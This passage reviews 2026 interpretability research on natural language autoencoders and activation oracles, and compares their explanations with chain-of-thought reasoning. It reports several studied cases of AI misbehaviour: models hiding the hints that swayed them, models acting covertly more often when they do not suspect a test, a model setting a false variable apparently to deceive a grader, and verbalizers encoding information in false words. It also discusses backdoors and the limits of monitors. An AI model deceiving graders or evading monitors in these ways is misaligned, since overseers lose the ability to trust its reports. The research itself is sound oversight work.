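*Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* (Sood, August 2026) describes a smaller audit, in which two open models answered opinion questions with and without pressure towards one option. The pressure could be a stated preference, a claim that most people chose that option, or four example questions that all had the same letter as the answer. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in the NLA explanations. The paper reports the classifier's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

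On the survey questions, the classifier scored 0.98 or higher at recovering the model's answer. It scored 0.81 and 0.92 at recovering the direction of the pressure, where Sood could measure it, but only 0.58 to 0.60 at detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer. Results were much better on a second dataset, at 0.83 to 0.92, but that dataset contains only 32 distinct statements, so the classifier may have benefited from repeated wording.

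The activations held more information about the change than the explanations did. A linear probe on the same activations scored 0.06 to 0.28 higher. The probe may have detected only something that correlates with a change, such as the lack of a firm opinion, so its score doesn't show that the model represented its answer as having changed. Sood also added to the explanations a sentence saying that the user's opinion had swayed the model. When this was true, the reconstruction was no better than with a sentence saying the opposite. Training on reconstruction would therefore not reward the verbalizer for including such a statement.

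The audit is self-published and covers only smaller models, and a classifier that counts words can miss meaning that a reader would notice. A language model did no better as a judge. Sood planted a word in the explanations of every swayed answer and no others, which should have made the task trivial, but the judge missed it.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested causal claims on a much wider range of behaviour. The paper's system, CHIVE, runs a model on real user prompts, picks out surprising responses and has an AI agent investigate each with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the function's range for certain inputs as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake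 appeared in only one of 30 responses.

An explanation of the mistake should help predict whether an edit will change the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the behaviour would change. Edits counted as real causes if they had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false candidates if they had moved it by at most 15. The false candidates were hard to dismiss because the investigating agent had thought each of them promising enough to test. In some conditions, Opus could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Each time it consulted the NLA, it could request explanations at up to 32 tokens, or 160 in all.

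Opus made no better predictions with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone, for either target model. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings. Opus used the tools' output, which sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the target model had memorised. But the output misled Opus or left out what mattered often enough to cancel the gain.

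The content of the explanations suggests why. They nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had a real effect. A reader of the explanations would learn that "max" and "min" were represented in the model when it described the range, but would still have to guess whether the names caused the mistake, which someone could also guess from the script alone.

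Bazzani and Mossing cite this result as a possible reason for their own flat scores on hints, since an activation may contain little about what the model would have done with a different prompt. CHIVE's finding of no gain applies only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that could change them, because using one would come close to running the experiment. So the result doesn't count against steering with edited explanations. The same kinds of tools did help in audits of models with planted motives, perhaps because a planted motive is a single hidden theme that recurs across many prompts, and explanations are more reliable about themes than about details or causes.

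### Training explanations on measured outcomes

If reconstruction doesn't reward true statements about causes, researchers can reward them directly by measuring the effects first. Li, Guo and colleagues do this to train a model to explain its own computations. They swap an activation (activation patching), record whether the model's answer changes, and use the result as the target for its explanation. Training then penalizes a false statement about the swap's effect, even if the statement identifies the activation well.

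Karvonen and colleagues trained models in a similar way on CHIVE's results. Each model was given its own transcript and trained to answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether its description of randomNum would change if the parameters had other names. The trained models became substantially better at answering such questions on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source. They also improved at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer to a multiple-choice question, although the training had not included such hints. The researchers say earlier training of this kind had generalised only narrowly, for example from one format of hint to another.

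The improvement does not show that the models inspect their own processing, and the researchers do not claim it does. A model could learn general rules about which edits tend to matter and apply them to its transcript as an outsider would. Training another model on the same examples would test this. If the second model predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, privileged access would not be needed to explain the result.

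The method also works best on questions that can be answered without it, since anyone who can name the edit can run it and see what happens. A free-form explanation would be more valuable because it could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write free-form explanations, but the results were weaker and mixed. The training targets were less reliable too. They were the investigating agent's own accounts of each behaviour, and the researchers expect many of them to be partly wrong or to leave out important causes.

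## Training changes meant to reduce false claims

Several teams have changed how they train verbalizers to make the explanations more accurate. A verbalizer can make fewer false claims either by recovering more of what the activation contains or by claiming less. If the museum explanation mentions "a museum" instead of "the Thornby Museum", it has one fewer false claim, but the reader still doesn't know which museum reopened. For each training change, it matters whether the verbalizer recovered more or claimed less, and whether the improved claims are about the source text or the model's processing.

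### A reward for accurate claims

Bazzani and Mossing had a judge model reward accurate claims directly. They started from NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had completed 500 steps of reinforcement learning. The verbalizers in these NLAs receive activations from 28 layers instead of the usual one, plus a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions. Bazzani and Mossing then trained the NLAs for 50 more steps, adding the judge's reward to the one for reconstruction.

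At each step, the verbalizer generates eight explanations of the same activation. Claude Opus 4.8 receives them in shuffled order, together with the source text and four sampled continuations of it, and gives each explanation a score *s* from 1 to 9. It checks claims about the text against the source, and claims about what comes next against the continuations. Specific, correct claims earn the most, false claims cost a lot, and vague statements earn almost nothing. The score changes the reward by

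0.0213 × (*s* − 5) / 4

so the best possible explanation gains 0.0213 and the worst loses the same amount. Bazzani and Mossing chose the constant so that the judge would account for about half of the variation in reward.

The accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially. Opus 4.8 also judged the accuracy test, so part of the gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. The baseline was the checkpoint at step 500 rather than an NLA with 50 more steps of ordinary training, but this probably matters less than the choice of judge.

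Only one other evaluation clearly got worse. When the researchers added a vector for a concept to the target model's activations, the explanations mentioned the concept less often than before the extra training. Bazzani and Mossing don't explain the drop, but the reward is a likely cause. The added concept is in the activation but not in the source text. During the extra training, the verbalizer lost reward for mentioning anything found in neither the text nor the continuations, so it may have learned to ignore signals that don't fit the text.

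The judge is also instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. That is fair, but explanations are limited to 150 tokens, so an unrewarded claim takes up space that a rewarded claim could fill. The gain in accuracy therefore applies to claims about the source text and, through the continuations, about what is likely to follow it.

### The trade between accuracy and vagueness

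Bazzani and Mossing had first tried penalizing false claims throughout training. False claims became rarer, but apparently because the explanations became vaguer and more hedged. One source text announces a Korean language programme's event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA's explanation wrongly places the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The explanation from the NLA trained with the penalty begins "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation" and adds that the setting is probably a university, but doesn't name one.

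A short calculation shows why such a reward favours vague text. Suppose that a correct name earns 1 point, a wrong name costs 1 point, and "a university" earns 0.1. If the verbalizer's name is right with probability *p*, giving it is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

which exceeds 0.1 only if *p* is above 55%. Dingeto's probes recovered specific facts from single activations only about 6% of the time, so a verbalizer with the same information should nearly always choose "a university".

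The vague text is accurate in that case, because the activation doesn't contain the name. Vagueness loses information only when the activation does contain the name and the verbalizer has learned to be vague everywhere. An overall vagueness rating doesn't separate these cases, but one could do so by finding facts that a probe can recover from the activation and checking whether the explanations stopped mentioning them. Bazzani and Mossing instead limited the problem in their final recipe by keeping the extra training short, and the judge's vagueness rating then rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

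Activation oracles have the same problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Such answers can't count as hallucinations, so an oracle with a low rate of false claims may still give many uninformative answers.

Researchers can also reduce false claims without training, by discarding answers that the oracle doesn't repeat. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried this on the models with a secret word. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers per item and kept a result only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right. But only 19.4% of the items still had an answer, so the filter also discarded roughly 60% of the right answers. It can't catch an error that the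 oracle makes every time, such as assigning Mohammad Aziz to Pakistan because of his name.

### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task instead of adding the source text to the reward. Under the standard recipe, a true statement adds nothing to the reward if it doesn't change the average of the activations compatible with the explanation, as with the word "horizontal" in the example with four directions. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and has to remove the noise.

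The method first rescales the activation to get *x*, then mixes it with random Gaussian noise *ε*:

*x*ₜ = *a* × *x* + *b* × *ε*, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

If *a* is close to 1, the copy is almost clean, and if *a* is close to 0, it is almost pure noise. The reconstructor receives *x*ₜ, the noise level and the explanation, and its output gives an estimate *ε̂* of the noise. The verbalizer's reward is the negative of the error in this estimate, added up over many noise levels:

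reward = −½ ∫ (average of ‖*ε* − *ε̂*‖²) dλ

Here λ is log(*a*²/*b*²) and runs from −8 (mostly noise) to 8 (mostly activation). The rest of the verbalizer's training stays the same, including the penalty for drifting from the preparatory stage.

In the example with four directions, suppose that the activation points right, at (1, 0), and that its noisy copy, divided by *a*, is (0.55, 0.5). At the noise level in Lek and colleagues' illustration (*b*/*a* = 0.6), the noisy copy implies a probability of about 51% that the original points right and about 44% that it points up. The best estimate is a compromise near (0.48, 0.41), and its squared distance from the activation is 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the squared distance to 0.01. The true statement now receives a reward of about log 2 over all noise levels, which equals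 the one bit of information that "horizontal" carries.

However, Flow-NLA doesn't reward truth as such. In the earlier example, a verbalizer that wrote "up" for both right and up had a lower loss than one that truthfully wrote "horizontal". Each word carries one bit about the activation, so Flow-NLA removes the false word's advantage here by rewarding both about equally. Lek and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their reward may still favour unsupported wording.

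The range of noise levels matters because an almost clean copy reveals the activation regardless of the explanation, while pure noise leaves only the average, as in the standard recipe. About 96% of the variation used to rank competing explanations came from the middle half of the range. An earlier version of the reward compared the activation with the reconstructor's samples. Lek and colleagues dropped it because the samples became too similar to one another during training.

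The table compares Flow-NLA with NLAs the same team trained using the standard recipe. Figures are percentages, except writing defects, which are counts per explanation.

| Target model | Training | Classification accuracy | Behaviour prediction | Assertion risk | Token coverage | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | standard | 79.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 68.3 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 54.7 | 0.99 |
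| Gemma-3-12B | standard | 84.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 44.2 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 33.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | standard | 77.5 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 41.5 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 38.9 | 0.75 |

Assertion risk was 8.5 to 17 points lower with Flow-NLA, and writing defects fell by a third to a half, but the source text still didn't support 61% to 73% of the assessed claims. The judge could classify the texts about as well as before. Predictions of whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma.

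A verbalizer that hardly changed during reinforcement learning would also avoid new false claims, since most of the increase under the standard recipe comes from that stage. But Flow-NLA's verbalizer probably did change. In the test with paired texts, such as the two about who lent the book, its explanations became much better at telling the pairs apart, almost as much as the standard ones did. They also can't have become very vague, or they would have failed that test. For Qwen and Gemma, the wrong text's explanation misled the judge a little less than under the standard recipe, as expected if the explanations contained fewer invented specifics.

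It is less certain that the noise-removal task caused the improvement. Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors rather than the current one used in the standard recipe, and the averaging alone could make training steadier. Lek and colleagues mention other technical differences between the runs that limit what they can attribute to the objective. Their judge leaves out claims about hidden computation, so the lower risk shows only that the explanations are more accurate about the text.

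### Recovering the source text first

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) splits the task between two models. In its method, AVPO, an *inverter* receives the activation at the last token of a text of at most 64 tokens and tries to reconstruct the text. A separate, frozen model then answers questions from the reconstruction, without access to the source text or the activation. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the fact was missing from the reconstruction or the second model misread it.

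The inverter first learns to reproduce source texts word for word. In the next stage, it writes eight reconstructions of each text, which receive a score:

score = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × anchors

The gist and detail terms measure how well the question-answering model can answer one gist question and one detail question from the reconstruction. The anchor term measures how well the names and numbers in the reconstruction match those in the source. Training then uses *direct preference optimization* to make high-scoring reconstructions more likely than low-scoring ones. Zhao and colleagues ran up to six rounds of this training.

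On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO beat the best earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist questions and 9.3 on detail questions. The earlier methods were activation oracles and similar question-answering systems, not NLAs. The inverter did worse than the best of these before preference training, so the gain comes from that stage. But Qwen3-32B provided the gist and detail scores in both training and testing, so the inverter may have partly learned what helps that particular model. The text also became more repetitive. With the best inverter for Llama, the share of reconstructions that were at least half repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

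The gain on detail questions doesn't mean that the inverter got more names right. In a smaller experiment with one round of training, rewarding only gist raised the detail score from 0.335 to 0.422 but lowered the score for matching names and numbers from 0.232 to 0.201. With all three terms in the reward, the matching score was 0.228, no better than before preference training.

Zhao and colleagues also tested AVPO on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients, a kind of text it had not been trained on:

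| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex | Key finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three question-answering methods | 1–9% | 87–99% | 32–39% | 99–100% | 1–4% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 11% |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% | 12% |
| Guessing without any text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 0% |

AVPO invented far fewer names but hardly ever gave the right one, so it evidently claimed less. The rate of invented names was already low before preference training, so this probably comes from AVPO's two-step design. An oracle that has to name the patient will nearly always give a name, whereas AVPO's second model can answer that the reconstruction doesn't contain one. Preference training made AVPO less accurate on two other facts and left its accuracy on the patient's sex no better than guessing without the text.

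Recovering the input is also a different task from explaining the model's state. A perfect inverter would return the news item about the Ellerby Museum, which the researcher already has. Its output would usefully show that the activation contains the name, but not that the model was about to produce a quotation. In another of the paper's tests, AVPO identified the intent of harmful requests more often than the earlier methods did. But that intent is part of the request, and training an inverter to reproduce the input does not reward it for reporting whether the target model recognised the request as harmful or was going to refuse it.

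### Training the target model

All of these changes leave the target model unchanged, so none can recover a fact that its activation doesn't hold. Dingeto found signs that such missing facts often limit the released Qwen NLA, whose explanations keep the gist of a text but lose specific facts. When a claim in an explanation was false, Dingeto looked for the true value in the target model's next-token predictions. The true value was among the top 50 candidates in 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA uses, and in 10.1% near the end of the network. Training the verbalizer with rewards for claims that the reconstruction depends on didn't help. Its score rose, apparently because it had learned to merge sentences, but the reconstruction depended on no more of the specific claims than before.

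Dingeto showed another problem besides storage, using small models trained on invented stories in which every fact is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror, yet the reconstructor recovered the activation from it almost perfectly. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another word made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on these false words. A second reconstructor, which had never trained on this verbalizer's text, mostly didn't rely on them. The verbalizer had learned to use false words to pass information to its own reconstructor, and this happened in all five runs of standard training.

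Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen facts readable. During training, a simple linear predictor at one layer has to identify these facts from the activation, and its error counts towards the model's loss:

loss = next-word loss + *w* × prediction loss

The target model therefore learns to store the facts in a form that a linear probe can recover. To check this, Dingeto discarded the predictors and fitted new probes, which recovered the chosen facts in the invented stories every time. New NLAs trained on these models stated the facts correctly nearly every time, without any private codes.

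The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. The chosen facts were which of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. With RECAP, 44% of the words that a new verbalizer stated were correct, compared with 6% without it. A probe that found as many of the words as the verbalizer did was right about 80% of the time, so the verbalizer still failed to report much of the activation's information correctly. Dingeto concludes that people should use the probe to check the text. RECAP barely worsened next-word prediction, but it didn't help with words outside the chosen set, and most of its effect disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors.

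RECAP also changes the model that researchers want to explain. When Dingeto swapped the stored facts between inputs, the model's behaviour barely changed, so the model stored the facts without using them. An explanation that states these facts accurately describes what the activation contains, but not how the model produces its output. Explanations may even become less informative about how the model produces its output if they fill up with facts that the model stores only because training required it.

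### What only the activation holds

Lek and colleagues considered supervising explanations with the source text but decided against it because it would bias the explanations away from information that only the activation can provide. For example, a verbalizer can't learn from the source text to report that a model was planning a rhyme or suspected it was being tested.

The evidence for such a bias is still limited. The best evidence is that the verbalizer mentioned injected concepts less often after Bazzani and Mossing's extra training. But they also tested the models with a secret word, which is likewise missing from the source text, and saw no meaningful decline. Fifty training steps may be too few for the bias to become clear, or the verbalizer may ignore only signals that clash with the text, as an injected concept usually does.

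An NLA can also become accurate about the text by copying it, because an audit would mark every copied phrase as supported. Bazzani and Mossing trained one variant that received activations from 12 consecutive positions. The longest passage its explanations shared with the source text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA.

Training data can instead come from what the model does next. For their improved oracles, Bauer and colleagues split the reasoning that the target model wrote before answering into two parts, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write questions about the second part. The oracle had to answer them from activations in the first part. Claude chose questions that were hard to answer from the first part's text alone, so that recovering that text would not be enough.

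With the new questions, the oracle's answers became more specific, but at first more of them contained invented details. After the researchers also supplied activations from several layers, trained on more of the model's own text and strengthened the activation's signal, the score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The concreteness score was also higher than the original oracle's (0.205 against 0.076), so the oracle had not simply become more cautious. However, a good guess about how the reasoning continues would score as well as an answer based on the activation, and the only safeguard against this is Claude's choice of questions.

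## How activation explanations differ from a chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Like an activation explanation, a chain of thought is fluent English that seems to report what a model was doing. Researchers have tested chains of thought for longer, but their findings may not apply to verbalizers, because the two texts have different writers and only the chain of thought takes part in producing the answer.

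### Whether the model uses the text

The target model writes its own chain of thought, one token at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model computes its answer partly from its own text. A separately trained verbalizer writes an activation explanation from a saved activation, and the target model never receives that explanation as input.

Suppose a model is asked how much a museum earns from 17 tickets at £6 each and one guidebook at £8. It writes "17 × 6 = 112, and 112 + 8 = 120" and answers £120. The multiplication is wrong, since 17 × 6 is 102, but the model may still have used it, because 112 + 8 is 120. A researcher can test this by changing 112 to 102 in the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the answer becomes £110, the model relied on the written number, and the wrong step was a faithful account of how it made its mistake.

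Now suppose a verbalizer receives the activation just before the answer and writes that a theatre is selling 15 tickets. Both details are false, and neither can have contributed to the £120. Correcting them would not change the answer, because the model has no access to the explanation. The words could affect the model only in a steering experiment, which would not be part of the original computation. To test the explanation, the researcher therefore has to check its claims against the source text and intervene on the activation itself.

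A model may also ignore its own written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) added mistakes to models' reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. Models relied heavily on the text in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used probes and steering, and found that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. In the ticket example, the model might already have settled on £120 and written 112 because it fits that answer. Correcting the 112 might then not change the answer.

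In other cases the chain of thought clearly affects what the model does. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, a press report from May 2026, describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of models that covertly pursue goals they shouldn't. The models acted covertly more often when the researchers removed signs from the reasoning that the model suspected a test, and less often when they added such signs. Deleting the words "safety evaluation" from an NLA's explanation could not change the model's behavior in this way.

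### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

The best-known failure of chains of thought is omission. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) demonstrated it. As Sood recounts, the researchers biased multiple-choice questions by always putting the correct answer in the same position or by saying which answer the user believed was right. The bias influenced the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention it and justified the answers on other grounds. Someone who read only the reasoning could not have detected this influence, which the researchers found because they knew what they had changed in the prompt.

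In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on newer models, which had been trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that acknowledged it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often to earn reward, they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

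Young then tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that contained one. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the type of hint, and averaged 35.5% for the type that models acknowledged least. The low figures from 2025 therefore don't apply to every current model, but even the best of the 12 failed to acknowledge about one in ten of the hints that changed its answer.

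These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young cites an earlier comparison in which three automatic classifiers, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore come from the classifiers, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large for that.

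A simple keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer, but length may also contribute to the gap. Thinking text is usually much longer than the answer, so a keyword is more likely to appear there by chance. A keyword match also shows only that the model mentioned something related to the hint. A model that writes "the user thinks it's C, but let me check" and then chooses C has mentioned the hint without saying that it affected the choice.

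Verbalizers tend to invent details, while chains of thought tend to omit them, though both can do either. If the prompt contains a professor's opinion, the chain of thought may leave the professor out, while an activation explanation may include a professor but give the wrong name and university. A reader can easily catch the invented university by checking the prompt. The omission is harder to notice because nothing in the text looks wrong.

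### What a monitor can get from the reasoning

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed explicitly treat chains of thought as an interpretability technique. It advises against relying on them without further checks, such as activation patching. But a chain of thought can be useful to a monitor even if it doesn't fully account for the computation. If a model writes that it is going to cheat on a task, the monitor has good reason to inspect its work, particularly since that sentence becomes part of the input for what the model writes next.

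Separately, a monitor may make poor use of the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. They gave these judges the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a correct reference answer. For analyses by a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. A human expert given the same material agreed with the original labels much more closely (a kappa of 0.56, against about 0.15 for the judges), so the material was not the main obstacle.

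In one of these analyses, the DeepSeek model wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of it. But the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the memory is sufficient. The judges accepted the analysis, while both human reviewers rejected it. As with the false multiplication, the model may still have used this claim to reach its conclusion. The monitor failed because it did not detect the error in the reasoning, and the error would have been just as hard to detect if the reasoning were perfectly faithful.

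Li, Ma and colleagues also studied factual questions with a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones in a small set of cases, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success. Seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour. The mechanism may be spread across many components, so this failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful, but the results give no evidence that the monitor succeeded because the reasoning was faithful.

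### The same kind of bias test on NLAs

Sood's audit of two released NLAs, described earlier, uses the same design, with target models from the Qwen and Gemma families. A trial counted as *swayed* if the pressure changed the model's answer to the favoured option. A stated opinion swayed each model in 47% of trials on one dataset. On the survey questions, different kinds of pressure swayed Qwen in 12% to 23% of trials and Gemma in 6% to 9%.

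The explanations revealed the answer, and often the pressure, but on the survey questions they hardly revealed whether one had changed the other. A comparison with the answer alone makes this result look worse. The table gives AUROC scores for detecting swayed cases on these questions (0.5 is guessing):

| Kind of pressure | From the answer alone | From the explanation | From a probe on the activation |
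|---|---|---|---|
| A described person's stated preference | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.683 |
| A claim that most people chose the option | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.859 |

The model's answer partly predicts whether it was swayed, because a model that didn't choose the favoured option can't have been. The explanations predicted this no better than the answer, which is visible without an NLA. For the claim about most people, even a probe limited to one dimension of the activation scored 0.765.

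Denamganaï's framework shows why this matters for oversight. A monitor with access to activations can outperform one that has only the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. The transcript already shows the pressure in the prompt and the answer in the output, so an explanation that reports only these adds nothing. The transcript doesn't settle whether the pressure caused the answer.

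NLA explanations reveal the pressure, but this doesn't show that they disclose such influences more reliably than chains of thought do. Sood took each activation at the last token of the prompt, where a verbalizer would often mention the pressure just by describing recent text. Sood's score of 0.81 also isn't comparable with the 39% acknowledgment rate from the hint studies, because a classifier can recover the direction of pressure from a pattern of words even if no explanation states it.

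Sood made one direct comparison, on the dataset with stated opinions. The same kind of classifier detected swayed cases slightly better from the NLA explanations than from the reasoning that the target models wrote, by less than 0.1. Because the dataset repeats wording, this is weak evidence that the explanations contain more information about influence than the models' reasoning.

### Whether either text is testimony

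Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA may be more honest than the model it describes. They compare it with asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether the conversation was a test. The model could lie, or it could use the whole conversation to work out an answer it had not considered at the time. A verbalizer receives only one activation, which they think makes new inferences harder. Its training rewards it for encoding that activation, so it "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest".

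Their audit of the altered Haiku 3.5 supports this. The verbalizer started as a copy of that model but still described the behaviour that the model had learned to hide. If the copy inherited a tendency to conceal, the NLA's training evidently did not preserve it completely.

But a verbalizer with no incentive to deceive can still be wrong or leave things out. Sood tested adding sentences about whether the user's opinion had swayed the model. Even the true sentence made the reconstruction worse than an unrelated sentence of similar length did, so the reward for encoding the activation would have discouraged the verbalizer from adding it.

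Šekrst and Geld emphasise that chains of thought and NLA explanations are both texts that a system learns to produce alongside a process, and that people then take as reports of that process. Training scores a chain of thought by the answer it leads to, and an NLA explanation by how well the activations can be reconstructed from it. A model can score well on either measure without describing itself accurately.

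They compare this with testimony. If someone says cilantro tastes like soap to them, listeners accept it because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. If the person adds that this is why they left the restaurant early, listeners should be more careful, since people often misjudge the causes of their own behaviour. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had picked a face they had rejected. Their explanations sounded much like those for real choices, and the researchers could identify them as false only because they had a record of the original choice.

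Šekrst and Geld argue that a report is evidence about a state only if the state caused the report and the report is about that state. They accept that an NLA meets the first condition, because the text comes from the activation. But they argue that reconstruction doesn't establish the second, because nothing ties the verbalizer's descriptions of what a state does to what it actually does. They answer the argument about honesty by noting that the people in such experiments were also sincere.

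This seems right for claims about causes and motives. For claims about the source text, the audits give verbalizers a track record, so readers have some basis for deciding what to believe. That record doesn't carry over to claims about the model's processing. The comparison also understates the advantage of being able to edit a chain of thought and see whether the answer depends on it.

This distinction is easy to miss in practice. When Claude Mythos Preview set a variable claiming that it had not used a macro, its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the NLA's explanations did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the explanations "suggest" that the model saw the variable as a trick. The Decoder, however, reports as fact that setting the variable was "a deliberate attempt to deceive the suspected grader".

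The two texts may differ because the model left its motive out of its reasoning, or because the verbalizer invented a motive that fits the script. Each would be the typical error for that kind of text. Researchers could test this by running the task many times, with and without telling the model that nobody will check the script. If the false variable appeared much less often when the model had no grader to mislead, that would support the NLA's account without relying on either text.

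If a chain of thought or an activation explanation doesn't mention an influence, that is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might take the absence of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence. The hint studies show how often a chain of thought omits an influence that changed the answer. A verbalizer may also be unable to express some of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other methods can detect it, and an NLA might then miss it too.
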